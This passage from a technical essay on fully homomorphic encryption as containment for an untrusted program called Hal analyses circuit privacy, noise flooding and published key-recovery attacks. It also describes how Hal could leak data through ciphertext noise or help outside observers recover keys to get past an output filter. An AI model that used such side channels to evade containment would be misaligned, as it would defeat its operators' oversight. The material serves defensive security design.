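A key holder who doesn't know the errors can still learn something from the size of the noise. In the noise analysis of TFHE's selection operation in Kluczniak's *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice*, the output inherits the noise of whichever input was selected, plus some new noise. For example, two memory cells might both hold 0, one with noise of standard deviation 4 and the other, after more computation, with noise of standard deviation 64. If Hal uses a secret bit to select one of them, the decrypted message is 0 either way. But a key holder who guesses "the noisy cell"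 whenever the noise exceeds 12 in size will be right about 92% of the time, ignoring the noise that the selection adds. Hal can send this signal without knowing any of the errors.

Ciphertexts made of polynomials can reveal more, because each coefficient has its own noise. With 2,048 coefficients, the key holder can measure the typical size of the noise accurately from a single ciphertext.

Measuring the noise requires the secret key, so an eavesdropper near the evaluator learns nothing more from it. The noise is an extra channel from Hal to the key holder, and it bypasses a filter that releases only one bit.

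### Circuit privacy

Cryptographers usually encounter this problem when a server's program must stay secret from a client. *Plug-and-Play Sanitization for TFHE* (Bourse and Izabachène, 2024) gives the example of a client, Alice, who sends encrypted data to a cloud provider and receives an encrypted diagnosis. Semantic security protects Alice's data but not the provider's method. Circuit privacy means that the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the method beyond what the diagnosis itself reveals, even to Alice, who has the secret key.

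Some applications don't need it. Kluczniak gives the example of a client looking up an entry in a server's database, where the query is secret but the database isn't.

The formal definition uses a simulator, an algorithm that receives only the evaluation key and the correct result and has to produce a convincing output ciphertext. A scheme has circuit privacy if

Δ((sk, Sim(ek, result)), (sk, Eval(ek, inputs, circuit))) is negligible.

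Here sk is the secret key, ek is the evaluation key, and Δ(·,·) is the statistical distance between two probability distributions (not the scaling factor Δ). Statistical distance is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to that outcome. It equals the largest advantage any observer could have in telling the distributions apart, even with unlimited computing power.

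In a box, the interpreter is public and the secret is Hal's encrypted data. The definition still applies because the simulator receives neither the circuit nor its inputs. If the simulator can imitate the output ciphertext given only that the released bit is 1, the key holder can learn nothing else from the ciphertext.

*Lecture 7* explains why plain GSW does not hide the circuit. The simulator would encrypt the result afresh, but a real output contains noise determined by the circuit, so the two distributions differ.

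Ordinary bootstrapping replaces the old noise but doesn't solve the problem. As Kluczniak notes, the input ciphertext and the evaluation key completely determine the output. If Alice suspects that the provider used one of a thousand known programs, and the provider's software adds no randomness, she can run all thousand on the ciphertexts she sent and see which one gives the ciphertext she received.

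The evaluator can hide little of the output's noise by adding a fresh encryption of 0, because fresh errors are small. If the existing noise is in the millions, adding an error of 3 barely changes it. The addition does make the vector a look freshly generated, and it leaves the message unchanged.

### Hiding the noise under more noise

The evaluator can hide the existing noise by adding a larger random error, a technique called noise flooding. If the noise e is known to lie between −B and B, the evaluator adds a whole number u chosen uniformly at random between −B′ and B′, where B′ is larger than B.

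The sum e + u is equally likely to be any of the 2B′ + 1 numbers from e − B′ to e + B′. For a different noise value f, the range has the same length but starts at f − B′. The two ranges overlap except for |e − f| numbers at each end, so the statistical distance between the sums is

½ × 2|e − f| / (2B′ + 1) = |e − f| / (2B′ + 1).

The worst case is e = B and f = −B, which gives 2B/(2B′ + 1), just under B/B′.

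In the multiplication example, the noise was 7 or 3. With B′ = 100, 7 becomes a number from −93 to 107, and 3 becomes a number from −97 to 103. An observer who sees 105 knows that the noise was 7, but most sums are possible in both cases. The statistical distance between the two distributions is 4/201, or about 0.02.

The toy scheme cannot tolerate so much noise, because decryption fails once the noise reaches 8. To tolerate noise of 107 and still have four messages, the key holder could increase Δ to 256 and the modulus from 64 to 1,024. That adds four bits to every number in a ciphertext, yet an advantage of 0.02 is still far from negligible.

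For a realistic scheme, Kluczniak aims for a statistical distance of 2⁻⁸⁰. Bootstrapping leaves noise of about 2²⁶, so the flooding noise has to be about 2¹⁰⁶ and the modulus about 110 bits long, compared with 48 bits in Kluczniak's design. A larger modulus with the same encryption errors makes the underlying LWE problem easier, so the polynomials need a higher degree. Even at degree 4,096, twice that of Kluczniak's design, the version with flooding falls short of 128-bit security.

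| | Flooding in one step | Kluczniak's randomized bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the modulus | 110 bits | 48 bits |
| Polynomial degree | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Polynomial multiplications per bootstrapping | 54,720 | 12,768 |
| Keys for the evaluator | 6,278 MB | 399 MB |

Flooding is more practical in leveled schemes, which often have large parameters anyway.

A distance of 2⁻⁸⁰ can be enough even alongside 128-bit encryption, because a statistical advantage grows with more samples, not with a faster computer. Someone who receives a million sanitized ciphertexts has an advantage of at most about 2⁻⁶⁰. A box that decrypts one ciphertext and then discards its key could use a larger distance, such as 2⁻²⁰. The noise could then change the probability of anything the operators do by at most one in a million, and the flood would need to be only about 2⁴⁶.

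### Washing the ciphertext in several rounds

In 2016, Léo Ducas and Damien Stehlé proposed replacing the huge flood with many small ones and bootstrapping between them. Kluczniak calls this method a washing machine. The evaluator starts from a ciphertext with noise of at most B and does the following.

1. It adds a random combination of published encryptions of 0. The vector a becomes almost perfectly random and independent of the old one. (B has to include the noise that these encryptions add.)
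2. It adds a random number between −B′ and B′, where B′ is only moderately larger than B. This partly hides the old noise.
3. It bootstraps the ciphertext, which keeps the message but brings the noise back down, making room for another flood.
4. It repeats these steps a fixed number of times.

To see why this works, take two ciphertexts of the same message, one from a long computation and the other freshly encrypted. After the small flood, the statistical distance between them is at most δ, so we can pair up the random choices in the two cases to make the ciphertexts identical with probability at least 1 − δ. Once identical, they remain so as long as the evaluator makes the same random choices for both, since bootstrapping the same ciphertext gives the same result.

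If they didn't become identical in the first round, they become identical in the second with probability at least 1 − δ, as before. After k rounds they can differ only if every round failed, which has probability at most δᵏ, so the statistical distance is at most δᵏ.

With B = 7 and B′ = 100, δ is 14/201, or about 0.07. After five rounds, the bound is about 1.6 in a million. A single flood would need a B′ of about 4.3 million to reach the same bound.

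The argument also provides the simulator that circuit privacy requires. The simulator encrypts the result afresh and washes the new ciphertext. Washing gives any two ciphertexts of the same message almost the same distribution, so the washed output from Hal's run is nearly indistinguishable from the simulator's output. The distribution depends on the message and the keys, but not on how the evaluator obtained the message.

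Washing a ciphertext by repeated bootstrapping removes all information about its old noise only if bootstrapping always preserves the message. If bootstrapping changes the message more often in noisy ciphertexts than in clean ones, the error rate reveals something about the old noise, and further washing can't remove that difference.

Ducas and Stehlé suggested 8 to 16 rounds for FHEW, a fast bootstrapping scheme that preceded TFHE, but warned that this was a rough estimate. Kluczniak found that the degree of FHEW's polynomials, 1,024, is too low for this method. Before each bootstrapping, the evaluator rounds the ciphertext to a modulus of twice the polynomial degree, which adds noise. Even with settings that favored correctness over speed and encryption security, decryption failed with a probability of about 2⁻³³. That limits statistical security to about 30 bits, however many rounds the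 evaluator runs.

With degree 2,048, Kluczniak found two workable sets of parameters. In one, each round has a distance of 2⁻¹⁶, so five rounds give 2⁻⁸⁰. In the other, the distance per round is only about 2⁻⁶·⁶, so the evaluator needs twelve rounds.

### Randomizing the multiplication itself

Also in 2016, Florian Bourse, Rafaël del Pino, Michele Minelli and Hoeteck Wee found a way to randomize the noise during the computation. As Kluczniak describes it, they changed the step that splits a ciphertext into digits. The number 5 is 1·4 + 0·2 + 1·1 in binary. If digits can be negative or greater than 1, it can also be written as 1·4 + 1·2 − 1·1 or 0·4 + 1·2 + 3·1. Their method picks one of the possible representations at random, with probabilities that follow a bell curve.

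The noise term e₁·x then varies from run to run, even for the same ciphertexts. Once one more small random number is added, this term provably follows almost the same bell curve whatever number the digits represent. The random digits have to be large enough for this, but they need not be exponentially larger than the existing noise.

Their method applies to circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. An evaluator can run such circuits as branching programs, which read one input bit at a time and use it to choose between two next states. The 2016 work gave no concrete parameters or implementation. *GG-GSW* (Nguyen, 2026) applies the technique to branching programs in a new leveled scheme, to protect the scheme when observers see decrypted results. Its flooding noise grows only polynomially with the security parameter.

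Hal's entire run is much too deep for this method, but the evaluator only has to randomize the end. In Kluczniak's design, the evaluator uses ordinary bootstrapping for every step except the last, which uses random digits.

The other noise term, μ₁e₂, needs a separate argument. At each selection in TFHE's bootstrapping, the two candidates are an encrypted table and a rotated copy of it. Rotation moves the table's errors and flips some of their signs. Because the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the inherited noise has the same distribution whichever candidate is selected. At the end, the evaluator adds a random combination of encryptions of 0 to randomize the vector a, and one more random number to finish masking the noise.

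Kluczniak measured both methods on a laptop processor, with parameters chosen for 128-bit encryption security and 80-bit statistical security. The randomized version spent much of its time generating Gaussian random numbers, so the table also includes results for a faster generator, which the security proof doesn't yet cover.

| Arithmetic | Sanitization method | Ordinary bootstrapping | Sanitized output |
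|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | One randomized bootstrapping | 0.14 s | 1.36 s |
| Integer | The same, with the faster generator | 0.14 s | 1.01 s |
| Integer | Five rounds of washing | 0.14 s | 2.03 s |
| Floating-point | One randomized bootstrapping | 0.27 s | 1.33 s |
| Floating-point | The same, with the faster generator | 0.27 s | 0.91 s |
| Floating-point | Twelve rounds of washing | 0.27 s | 7.10 s |

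Bourse and Izabachène developed another randomized bootstrapping method for TFHE at about the same time. According to Kluczniak, their 2022 preprint reported 4.68 to 21 seconds per sanitized ciphertext, depending on how many random numbers the machine had prepared in advance. Those tests reused a single random ciphertext. A real run would need 612 fresh ones for each output, which would take 7.6 hours to prepare at about 45 seconds each.

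Hwang (2025), in *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation*, considers all the earlier methods highly impractical. Hwang's algorithm leaves bootstrapping unchanged and adds one light randomization step before it and another after.

These speed differences matter to a server that answers thousands of clients, but even the seven-second method would add almost nothing to the total running time of a box that runs for months and releases one bit.

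### When a decryption device is enough

The operators may not need sanitization if they never see the noise. For example, the secret key might exist only inside a trusted device that computes b − a·s, rounds the result, outputs the decrypted message and erases everything else. Any information Hal has hidden in the noise would then stay inside the device.

The device has to discard the noise completely. A debugging log of unrounded values would expose the noise, and so would a warning light that comes on when the noise nears the limit. The processor handles the unrounded value, so the device's power use and timing must not reveal the noise either.

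Rounding also has to remove all the noise from the answer. Exact schemes do this as long as the noise stays within its limit, but approximate schemes such as CKKS leave some of it in the decrypted result. If Hal can push the noise over the limit in an exact scheme, the message changes, as it did when the toy scheme turned a 3 into a 0. The designers therefore need parameters that make such failures negligible for every program Hal could be, not just on average over typical programs, since Hal may look for unusual computations that produce a lot of noise.

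Finally, nobody should be able to get both the output ciphertext and the secret key outside the device. If the operators archive the ciphertext and someone later extracts the key, that person can read the information in the ciphertext's noise. Sanitizing the ciphertext before archiving it would remove that information. Sanitizing wouldn't help if the person had also recorded the evaluator's memory, because the key would decrypt the intermediate results stored there.

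Sanitization is more useful when the operators can't rely on one trusted device. They might instead use threshold decryption, which splits the secret key among several people so that no one can decrypt alone. Each person computes part of the decryption, and combining the parts can expose the noise to all of them. Smart and Walter (2025), in *Error-Simulatable Sanitization for TFHE and Applications*, show that Bourse and Izabachène's method can be used for a form of threshold decryption in which a server assists. A simulator can reproduce the distribution of the noise left after sanitization, so seeing that noise reveals nothing about the computation.

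The evaluator also has to keep the random numbers it uses for sanitization secret from the key holder, who could otherwise subtract the flooding noise and recover the original noise. They don't weaken the proof about the evaluator's emissions, because they are independent of the program and the attacker in the security game can generate its own.

Most of these methods also assume that the key holder generated the keys honestly. A dishonest key holder could publish faulty "encryptions of 0" that fail to randomize the output. To prevent this, Hwang has the key holder prove that the public keys have the right form, using a zero-knowledge proof that doesn't reveal the secret key. *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles*, by Döttling and Dujmovic, also addresses dishonest key holders. A box needs this protection only if its designers distrust the key holder and can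 keep the key holder away from the evaluator's memory.

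## Recovering the secret key from correctly produced decrypted results

Semantic security doesn't cover an attacker who sees decrypted results, but a useful cryptographic box has to release at least one. With some homomorphic schemes, anyone who sees enough of them can calculate the secret key, even if the key holder's machine leaks nothing and the evaluator computes every ciphertext honestly.

### A security game with decrypted results

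Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, added decrypted results to the security game. They called the stronger requirement IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption.

1. The referee generates the keys, tosses a coin and gives the attacker everything public.
2. The attacker submits pairs of messages. The referee encrypts the first message of each pair if the coin shows heads and the second if it shows tails.
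3. The attacker chooses computations to run on these ciphertexts. The referee runs them homomorphically and notes what each result should be for heads and for tails.
4. The attacker asks for decryptions. The referee decrypts a result only if it should be the same for heads and for tails.
5. The attacker guesses the coin.

Suppose the attacker submits the pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3). The numbers in each pair add up to 8, so the referee will decrypt the sum. The referee will refuse to decrypt the first number minus the second, because the result is −2 for heads and 2 for tails, which would reveal how the coin landed. The attacker also can't request the decryption of a ciphertext it has altered or made up.

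Suppose a coin flip decides whether the box runs Hal or a harmless program, and the automatic test answers "no" for both. Under IND-CPA-D security, someone who recorded every ciphertext and then learns that the answer was "no" still can't tell which program ran. Semantic security alone doesn't guarantee this.

Li and Micciancio proved that the two requirements are equivalent for exact schemes. The attacker knows the messages and the computation, so it can work out the right result itself and learns nothing new from the decryption. The proof assumes that decryption gives the right result except with negligible probability.

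### Why a CKKS result gives away the key

CKKS, the main approximate scheme, leaves the noise in the decrypted result. Real-world data usually already contains measurement errors, so a little more noise often does no harm. Leaving the noise in lets CKKS work without a large scaling factor and lets the evaluator compute for longer before bootstrapping.

An approximate version of the toy scheme would leave out the scaling and the rounding. Take the key (1, 0, 1) and the vector a = (13, 50, 27) again. The message 20 with an error of 2 gives b = 40 + 20 + 2 = 62. Decryption gives 62 − 40 = 22, which is close to 20. But an observer who has the ciphertext and sees the result can subtract 22 from 62 and learn that, modulo 64,

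13s₁ + 50s₂ + 27s₃ = 40.

This equation is exact because the decrypted result has removed the error that protected the key. With a few more results, the observer can solve for the key by ordinary algebra. *HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a system for fine-tuning models under homomorphic encryption, points out that the observer doesn't need to know the message. The evaluator's computation doesn't matter either, because an output ciphertext has the same form as a fresh one.

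In practice, CKKS ciphertexts consist of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so one decrypted result can provide thousands of equations, often enough to recover the whole key. However, the software converts the decrypted polynomial into a list of complex numbers, and the attacker has to convert this list back without any rounding error.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib, four libraries that implemented CKKS. They computed the variance of 32,768 encrypted numbers, and approximations of the logistic and exponential functions, with 100 runs per library for each setting. For most settings, the attack recovered the key every time, within seconds. For the variance, it failed only in some runs that combined the highest precision with numbers of 64 or more, because of rounding errors. Libraries with more accurate arithmetic were easier to attack. Li and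 Micciancio also described, but didn't implement, a slower attack for the remaining cases, and considered those settings insecure too.

In their example, hospitals pool encrypted patient records, and a researcher who makes a legitimate query and receives an average could use it to recover the key and read every hospital's records. The operators of a box would make the same mistake if they published a list of CKKS numbers from Hal at full precision, and Hal wouldn't have to do anything to cause the leak.

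### Repairing CKKS

The usual fix is to flood each decrypted result with fresh noise before anyone sees it. Li, Micciancio and colleagues introduced this version of the fix in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*. In *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, Ogilvie (2025) looks for ways to use less noise.

The flood has to hide noise that depends on the data. *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Stehlé, 2024) gives the example of adding up the squares of one list of numbers and subtracting the squares of another list of the same length. The result is 0 whether all the numbers are 0 or all are 1, but the noise is larger for the 1s, so an observer can tell the two cases apart if the flood is too small.

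*HE-OFT* warns that an attacker who can repeat a query can also average away the noise added by the flood. Suppose the flood has a standard deviation of 25.6 and the key holder decrypts the same ciphertext 65,536 times, with fresh noise each time. The average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the attacker can nearly always round it to the correct whole number and get an exact equation again. The *HE-OFT* prototype's added noise is only eight times that of a fresh encryption, a value taken from the library's own tests.

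By 2024, most libraries had responded to the attack. *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, by Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, reports that OpenFHE, HElib and HEAAN had added flooding and that Lattigo rounded its results. SEAL only warned users not to share decrypted CKKS results.

### Decryption failures in exact schemes

Li and Micciancio concluded that only approximate schemes had this problem. *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Cheon, Choe and colleagues, 2024) showed that the major exact schemes, as libraries commonly configure them, have it too. The equivalence proof requires a negligible chance of a wrong result, but designers accept a higher chance because it makes the scheme faster. Stehlé, one of the paper's authors, put typical failure rates between 2⁻¹⁵ and 2⁻⁵⁰.

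Their simplest attack uses an AND gate. The attacker submits the pairs (true, false) and (false, false), and asks for the AND of the two ciphertexts. The result should be false for both heads and tails, so the referee agrees to decrypt it. Usually the result is false and the attacker learns nothing. But if the second ciphertext has so much noise that it decrypts to true, the gate returns the first ciphertext's value, which reveals the coin.

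If failures happen with probability p, the attacker's advantage is p. The attacker can raise it by preparing N encryptions of false, computing the AND of the first ciphertext with each of them, and combining the results with OR gates. Decrypting the single resulting bit then gives an advantage of about Np. With p = 2⁻⁴⁰ and N = 2³⁰, the advantage is about one in a thousand.

This attack adds little to the danger from a box, because Hal can already set the released bit to either value. Attacks that recover the key are much worse, because they expose everything else.

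### Adding an encryption of zero to itself

Cheon and colleagues' attack on BFV makes the noise appear where the message should be. In the toy scheme, an encryption of 0 with an error of 2 has a = (13, 50, 27) and b = 42. The attacker adds the ciphertext to itself, adds the result to itself, and does this four times in all, which multiplies everything by 16:

- the vector becomes (16, 32, 48) modulo 64;
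- b becomes 672, which is 32 modulo 64.

To decrypt this, the key holder subtracts 16 + 48 = 64, which is 0 modulo 64, from 32 and divides by the scaling factor of 16. The result is 2 instead of the expected 16 × 0 = 0, and this 2 is the original error. The attacker subtracts it from 42 and gets the exact equation 13s₁ + 50s₂ + 27s₃ = 40.

In OpenFHE, with polynomials of degree 4,096 and a scaling factor of about 2⁴⁴, the attack needed 44 doublings. It used only additions, so it was practically instantaneous. By the usual noise estimate, the chance of a wrong result was effectively zero. This estimate assumes that the noises in two added ciphertexts are independent and partly cancel, so each addition multiplies the noise by about 1.4. But adding a ciphertext to itself doubles the noise, because nothing cancels. Stehlé later explained more specifically that OpenFHE multiplied its error bound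 by the number of additions, 44, when the noise had grown by a factor of 2⁴⁴.

Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, found a related attack at about the same time. The attacker only needs to know whether a result is wrong. Suppose a scheme with modulus 1,024 encrypts single bits and decrypts an encryption of 0 correctly as long as the noise is below 256. The attacker has an encryption of 0 whose noise is 7, but doesn't know this value. The ciphertext still decrypts to 0 when multiplied by 32, but decrypts to 1 when multiplied by 64. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval between these multipliers and finds that 36 still gives 0 and 37 gives 1. The noise must therefore lie between 6.92 and 7.11, so it is 7.

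The error could also be −7. To compare the signs of two errors, the attacker multiplies each ciphertext until its error is just below the limit, then adds the ciphertexts. The sum decrypts to 1 if the signs match, because the combined error passes the limit, and to 0 if they differ, because the errors cancel. After collecting enough errors with the same sign, the attacker solves the equations twice, once assuming all the errors are positive and once assuming they are all negative, and tests both candidate keys.

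| Library and scheme | Estimated security | Decryptions | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHElib, TFHE | 128 bits | 146,072 | 0.2 seconds |
| SEAL, BGV | 227 bits | 661,647 | 52 seconds |
| SEAL, BFV | 227 bits | 664,138 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Lattigo, BFV | 217 bits | 326,947 | 1 minute 25 seconds |
| OpenFHE, BGV | 256 bits | 3,475,514 | 68 minutes 50 seconds |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 256 bits | 6,630,736 | 75 minutes 30 seconds |

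Checri and colleagues report that the attack typically takes less than an hour on an average laptop. HElib resisted it because it tracks an upper bound on each ciphertext's noise and does not decrypt when that bound gets too high.

Both groups also attacked threshold decryption. Everyone who holds a share of the key normally sees the result, so any of them could be the attacker. With five parties and the small amount of masking noise Lattigo added by default, the attack by Checri and colleagues took about 18 minutes.

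### Learning a TFHE key from failed gates

TFHE libraries usually bootstrap after every gate, so an attacker can't let the noise build up. Cheon and colleagues instead waited for bootstrapping to fail by chance. The evaluator rounds each ciphertext to a smaller modulus before bootstrapping, and anyone with the ciphertext can calculate the rounding errors. Only the errors at positions where the key entry is 1 affect the result, and bootstrapping usually fails when these errors add up to a large positive number.

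In failed gates, therefore, the rounding errors lean toward positive values where the key entry is 1, and average out to zero where it is 0. Suppose three failed gates under a three-entry key had these rounding errors:

- 0.4, −0.1, 0.3
- 0.2, 0.3, 0.5
- 0.3, −0.2, 0.4

The averages are 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which suggests the key is (1, 0, 1). Real keys are longer and the bias in the averages is weaker, so the attacker needs more failures.

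The researchers tested this on TFHE-rs, Zama's library. They changed the parameters so that about 1% of gates failed, and recovered 597 of the 600 key entries from a million attempts. With the default parameters, the failure rate was about 2⁻⁴⁰, so they simulated the failures and recovered the whole key from 256 of them. An attacker would need to run around 2⁴⁰ gates to produce each real failure, which would take more than 300 years on one processor thread at 10 milliseconds per gate. Stehlé estimated that the full attack would take about 2¹⁶, or 65,000, processor years.

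Nearly all of that time is spent on ordinary gate evaluation, which the operators of a large box would be doing anyway. A data center with a million processors would finish in about 24 days.

The attacker also has to know which gates failed. Hal could find out by computing "true AND true" repeatedly and noting each step at which the answer was false. Hal can't see the rounding errors, but an observer who recorded the ciphertexts can, so Hal would only have to get its list of steps out. Identifying 256 gates among 2⁴⁸ takes at most 48 bits each, or about 1.5 kilobytes in total. The interpreter runs many gates in each step, so the observer might need a longer list to work out which of them had failed. The list would fit in the output of a box that released a few pages of text, but not one that released a single bit.

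A much lower failure rate prevents the attack, but operators have to consider the failure probability over the whole run. At 2⁻¹²⁸ per gate, a run of 2⁶⁰ gates has a failure probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁸. In 2024, some defaults had much higher failure rates. Concrete, a compiler for TFHE-rs, had a rate of about 2⁻¹⁷, or one failure every 22 minutes at 10 milliseconds per gate. OpenFHE's parameter sets for schemes of this type had failure rates from 2⁻³³ to 2⁻¹⁰¹. Its CKKS bootstrapping also failed with a probability between 2⁻²² and 2⁻⁵⁷, according to Stehlé, and those failures allow a similar attack.

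Larger parameters reduce failures but slow down computation. Zama's *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes new methods for the rounding step that make failures rarer without noticeably reducing speed.

### Attacks that don't need failures

*IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping* (Liu, Wang and Fisch, 2025) attacks a newer, much faster kind of bootstrapping that also applies a function to the message. The attack recovers the key from every existing version within ten minutes, and from some within one. It works even if the failure rate is negligible, so the repair for ordinary TFHE doesn't stop it. The equivalence proof for exact schemes doesn't help either, because "relaxed" bootstrapping weakens the correctness requirement that the proof relies on.

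The attack uses the errors from the rounding step. Liu, Wang and Fisch propose a different rounding procedure that adds almost no overhead and, they say, stops all existing attacks based on these errors. They also argue that IND-CPA-D is too weak for some applications, even when the attacker only observes, and define a stronger version called IND-CPA-DR, where the R stands for randomness.

Combining two schemes can create a new weakness. A designer might run Hal's neural network in CKKS, which is fast for that purpose, and then switch to an exact scheme for the yes-or-no test. *How (not) to Switch FHE Schemes* (Santato and Zanotto, 2026) shows that PEGASUS, a published method for switching from CKKS to the exact scheme FHEW, isn't IND-CPA-D secure. Santato and Zanotto wrote a working demonstration that recovers the key, and they also set out conditions under which a combination of schemes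 is secure.

### Parameters for a declared computation

Alexandru and colleagues, some of whom help develop OpenFHE, dispute that most of these attacks show a flaw in the schemes or libraries. A user normally knows in advance which computation to run, and the library chooses parameters for it. They argue that an attacker who then runs a different computation is misusing the library.

In application-aware security, the user declares a class of computations, including the allowed inputs, before generating the keys. The attacker in the security game may use only computations from this class. If the parameters keep the failure probability negligible for every computation in the class, semantic security and IND-CPA-D are equivalent for an exact scheme.

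For example, a user might declare the sum of 10,000 separately encrypted numbers, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀. Independent errors partly cancel, so the noise grows by a factor of about 100. Adding one ciphertext 10,000 times gives the same answer as adding 10,000 separate encryptions of the same number, but the noise grows by a factor of 10,000. Alexandru and colleagues treat this as a separate computation that the user must also declare. When they correctly declared the additions in the BFV attack, OpenFHE chose larger parameters.

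The reply is less convincing for TFHE-rs, because Cheon and colleagues used its default parameters in their simulation. Alexandru and colleagues accept that a failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ is too high to meet their definition of correctness, and call this a weakness of the library.

Application-aware security makes sense for a hospital that always computes the same averages, but in a box, an adversary has chosen the program. The operators can declare the interpreter's circuit and the number of steps, and Hal can't change either. But Hal is the encrypted input, so it determines every value the circuit handles. If the interpreter adds ciphertexts directly, an ordinary program that doubles a number 44 times could affect the noise in the same way as the BFV attack.

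Alexandru and colleagues' guidelines suggest estimating the noise by running the computation on representative inputs, but this wouldn't account for a Hal that deliberately produces noise. The evaluator also can't check whether encrypted inputs fall within the declared class. The person who encrypts Hal can check the file, but may not be able to predict what values Hal will produce after a billion steps. This matters most for CKKS, whose noise can depend on the size of the numbers. The operators should therefore include every possible program of the given length in the declared class.

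### How much k decrypted bits can help

Even if the scheme has an undiscovered weakness of this kind, a small output limits how much an attacker can gain from it. Suppose an attacker has recorded all the ciphertexts, sees k decrypted bits, and finds the key with probability p. A second attacker who has the same ciphertexts but sees no decrypted bits can toss a coin for each missing bit, then proceed exactly as the first would.

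All k tosses are right with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and in that case the second attacker does just as well as the first. So the second attacker finds the key with probability at least p/2ᵏ. But this attacker has only what semantic security already allows for, so its chance of success is at most some small number ε. Therefore

p ≤ 2ᵏ × ε.

This holds for exact and approximate schemes, regardless of what Hal computes or how often decryption fails. The table applies it to an attacker that stops almost immediately and to one that performs 2⁸⁵ operations, the number given earlier for a year-long run.

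| Decrypted bits | 128-bit security, very short attack | 128-bit security, 2⁸⁵ operations | 256-bit security, 2⁸⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻⁴³ | 2⁻¹⁷¹ |
| 1 | 2⁻¹²⁷ | 2⁻⁴² | 2⁻¹⁷⁰ |
| 40 | 2⁻⁸⁸ | 1/8 | 2⁻¹³¹ |
| 128 | 1 | 1 | 2⁻⁴³ |

Each decrypted bit at most doubles the attacker's chance of success, so with 128-bit security the bound reaches 1 after 128 bits of output. At that point it no longer rules out an attack, though one may not exist. The fastest attack in Checri and colleagues' tests needed 146,072 decryptions, and the attack on CKKS used long lists of precise numbers.

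However, a box with the faulty interpreter that lets Hal read the key could come close to the bound, because each output bit could be one bit of the key.

The k bits must include everything that anyone learns from the decryption. If the decryption device refuses to answer when the noise is too high, as HElib does, a one-bit test has three possible outcomes: yes, no and a refusal. The second attacker then guesses correctly one time in three, so the factor is 3 instead of 2. If the operators see the noise itself or a timing difference, they must count that too.

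The bound gives another reason to use a new key for each run. If the operators run Hal 1,000 times, with a new key each time, and release one bit per run, the chance that an attacker finds any of the keys is at most 2,000 × ε. If they use one key for all 1,000 runs, the bound becomes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × ε, which is useless. Li and Micciancio constructed artificial approximate schemes that stay secure for a chosen number of decryptions and reveal the whole key at the next one, so past decryptions without a key recovery are little evidence that the next one is safe.

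### Who could use the key

As with a key leaked through a faulty interpreter, a key recovered this way would mainly benefit someone outside the box who had copied the evaluator's ciphertexts. Hal could write a message of any length in its memory and use its small output only to help that observer find the key. A few kilobytes of output might let the observer decrypt a terabyte.

The observer needs both the ciphertexts and the decrypted results to recover the secret key. Operators who release more than a few bits of decrypted results should therefore restrict access to the evaluator's memory from the start of the run. Deleting the ciphertexts afterward doesn't help if someone has already copied them.

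The observer could also be one of the operators. If the secret key exists only inside a sealed device that releases filtered answers, nobody on the staff can decrypt the rest of Hal's output, even if they are curious or find Hal's answers persuasive. But the staff can see those answers and can probably copy the evaluator's memory. If the answers reveal the key, any staff member could bypass the filter without touching the device.

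## Faulty or altered ciphertexts, and what an operator's reaction gives away

The attacks that recover a key from honestly computed results assume that the evaluator ran the right computation. But a memory error, a software bug or a person with access to the evaluator may have changed the ciphertext before it reached the key holder. The key holder can't tell by looking, because a damaged ciphertext looks as random as a good one.

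### Faults on the evaluator

A fault on the evaluator can't by itself reveal anything about the program. The evaluator has no secret key, so a fault only turns some ciphertexts into other ciphertexts, and the attacker in the security game could make the same changes to its own copy.

The fault can still ruin the answer. In the toy scheme, the ciphertext of the message 1 ended in the number 58, or 111010 in binary. Suppose a memory error flips one of those six bits. Flipping any of the last four changes the noise but leaves it below the limit of 8, so the message is still 1. Flipping the second bit turns 58 into 42, which decrypts to 0, and flipping the first turns it into 26, which decrypts to 3. If the evaluator then bootstraps the ciphertext, it gets a clean encryption of the wrong message, and its form doesn't reveal the error.

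In *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption*, Mu, Bian and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in CKKS. They flipped one random bit per run during operations in the OpenFHE library, then decrypted the result without further faults. About 22% of the flips changed the answer without causing a crash or an error message. Usually every number packed into the ciphertext was wrong, sometimes by as much as 10¹²⁵. Homomorphic computation often takes over 10,000 times as long as ordinary computation, which leaves far more time for hardware faults to occur, and operators should expect some on a machine that runs for months.

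Mu and colleagues also tested two ways to catch faults without using the secret key. Running each step twice and comparing the results cut the rate of silent errors to below 0.1%, but roughly doubled the running time. Checksums, which compare a simple sum of a step's inputs with a weighted sum of its outputs, did about as well and added only 13–16% to the running time.

Faults on the key holder's machine are more dangerous. According to Mu and colleagues, most earlier work on faults in lattice cryptography concerns attackers who disturb decryption to extract the key. Accidental faults there are also hard to notice. *On the Sensitivity to Errors in Homomorphic Computing* (2026) explains that a hardware error in CKKS can be indistinguishable from the scheme's own noise. A key holder could decrypt twice and compare the results, but this would give an eavesdropper a second power trace of decryption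 with the same key.

### A ciphertext that decrypts to the key

Someone who can choose what the key holder decrypts and see the results can learn the key. In the toy scheme, the vector (0, 0, 0) with the number 0 decrypts to 0 under any key. Subtracting the scaling factor, 16, from the first entry modulo 64 gives (48, 0, 0), still with the number 0. To decrypt this, the key holder multiplies 48 by the first key entry, which is 1, and subtracts the result from 0. That leaves −48, or 16 modulo 64, so the decrypted message is 1. If the first key entry had been 0, the message would have been 0.

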